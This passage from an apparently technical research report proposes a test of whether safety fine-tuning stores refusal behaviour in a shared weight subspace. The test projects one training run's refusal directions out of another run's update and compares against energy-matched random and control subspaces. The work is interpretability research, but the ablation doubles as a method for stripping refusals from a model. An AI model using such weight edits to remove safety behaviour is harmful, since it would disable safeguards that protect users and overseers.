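Directions matter, then, but two updates can have the same effect without sharing any. Suppose the first two entries of every input to a layer are equal, so that $x = (a, a)$. The updates

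$$D_1 = u\,(1, 0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad D_2 = u\,(0, 1)$$

both add $a\,u$ to the output. Their input directions are perpendicular and their signed cosine is zero, yet they do exactly the same thing on every input that occurs. Something similar can happen on the output side if later layers respond to two directions in the same way. The reverse is also possible, as with an update and its negative.

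A simple improvement is to collect real inputs to the layer as the columns of a matrix $X$ and calculate the signed cosine between $D_1X$ and $D_2X$, which would be 1 in the example. Computing it separately for harmful and harmless prompts would show whether two safety runs agree mainly on the harmful prompts, as they should (this report's suggestion). This cosine still covers only one layer at a time, so the final test has to use the whole model.

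### A test across runs

If a subspace is both stable and specific to safety, removing it from another run should reduce refusals and leave other abilities mostly intact. This report suggests the following test:

1. Train two safety runs from the same base model, with different seeds and examples. Add a matched control that has the same amount of training and the same answer format, but only harmless requests.
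2. Estimate a top-$k$ subspace from run 1 and another from the control. Choose $k$ with prompts that you won't use in the final test.
3. In every matrix, replace run 2's update $D_2$ with $(I - P_1)D_2$, where $P_1$ projects onto run 1's subspace. This tests whether run 2's refusals need those directions. Using $P_1D_2$ instead tests whether the directions are enough.
4. Repeat this with run 2's own subspace, the control's subspace and several random subspaces that contain the same energy. Also shrink the whole update uniformly to the same size.
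5. Measure refusals on harmful requests from a new source, and check refusals of harmless requests, mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following. Express each change as a share of the difference between the base model and run 2.
6. Exchange the two runs and repeat the test with further pairs, because a new seed alone can change safety scores by several percentage points.

Matching the energy is important because run 1's subspace will usually remove less of $D_2$ than run 2's own subspace. Suppose the top 16 directions of an 896 by 896 update hold 20 percent of its energy, and the two runs' subspaces overlap by 0.32. Removing run 2's subspace then removes 20 percent of the energy, while removing run 1's removes only about 7 percent. To remove the same energy, a random subspace would need about 179 directions in the first case and 66 in the second (this report's calculation). If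 the comparison used 16 random directions in both cases, even a subspace that isn't specific to safety would look important.

The pattern of results would distinguish three explanations:

| Subspace removed from run 2 | Stable and specific to safety | Used by fine-tuning in general | Specific to one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 2's own | Mainly refusals fall | Refusals and abilities fall | Refusals fall, perhaps with abilities |
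| Run 1's | Mainly refusals fall | Refusals and abilities fall | Same as random |
| Control's | Same as random | Refusals and abilities fall | Same as random |

Results will probably be mixed. If removing either run 1's subspace or the control's reduces refusals, one can take the control's directions out of run 1's subspace and test what remains. A small remainder that still affects mainly refusals would be much better evidence for a safety subspace than any overlap score.

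None of the four studies compared above transfers a subspace between models from independent safety training runs. Zhou and colleagues come closest by using one subspace and one safety vector from an aligned model to repair several separately fine-tuned models. But all of those models inherited their refusals from the same release, so the repairs could work just as well even if another alignment run would have encoded refusals in a different subspace.
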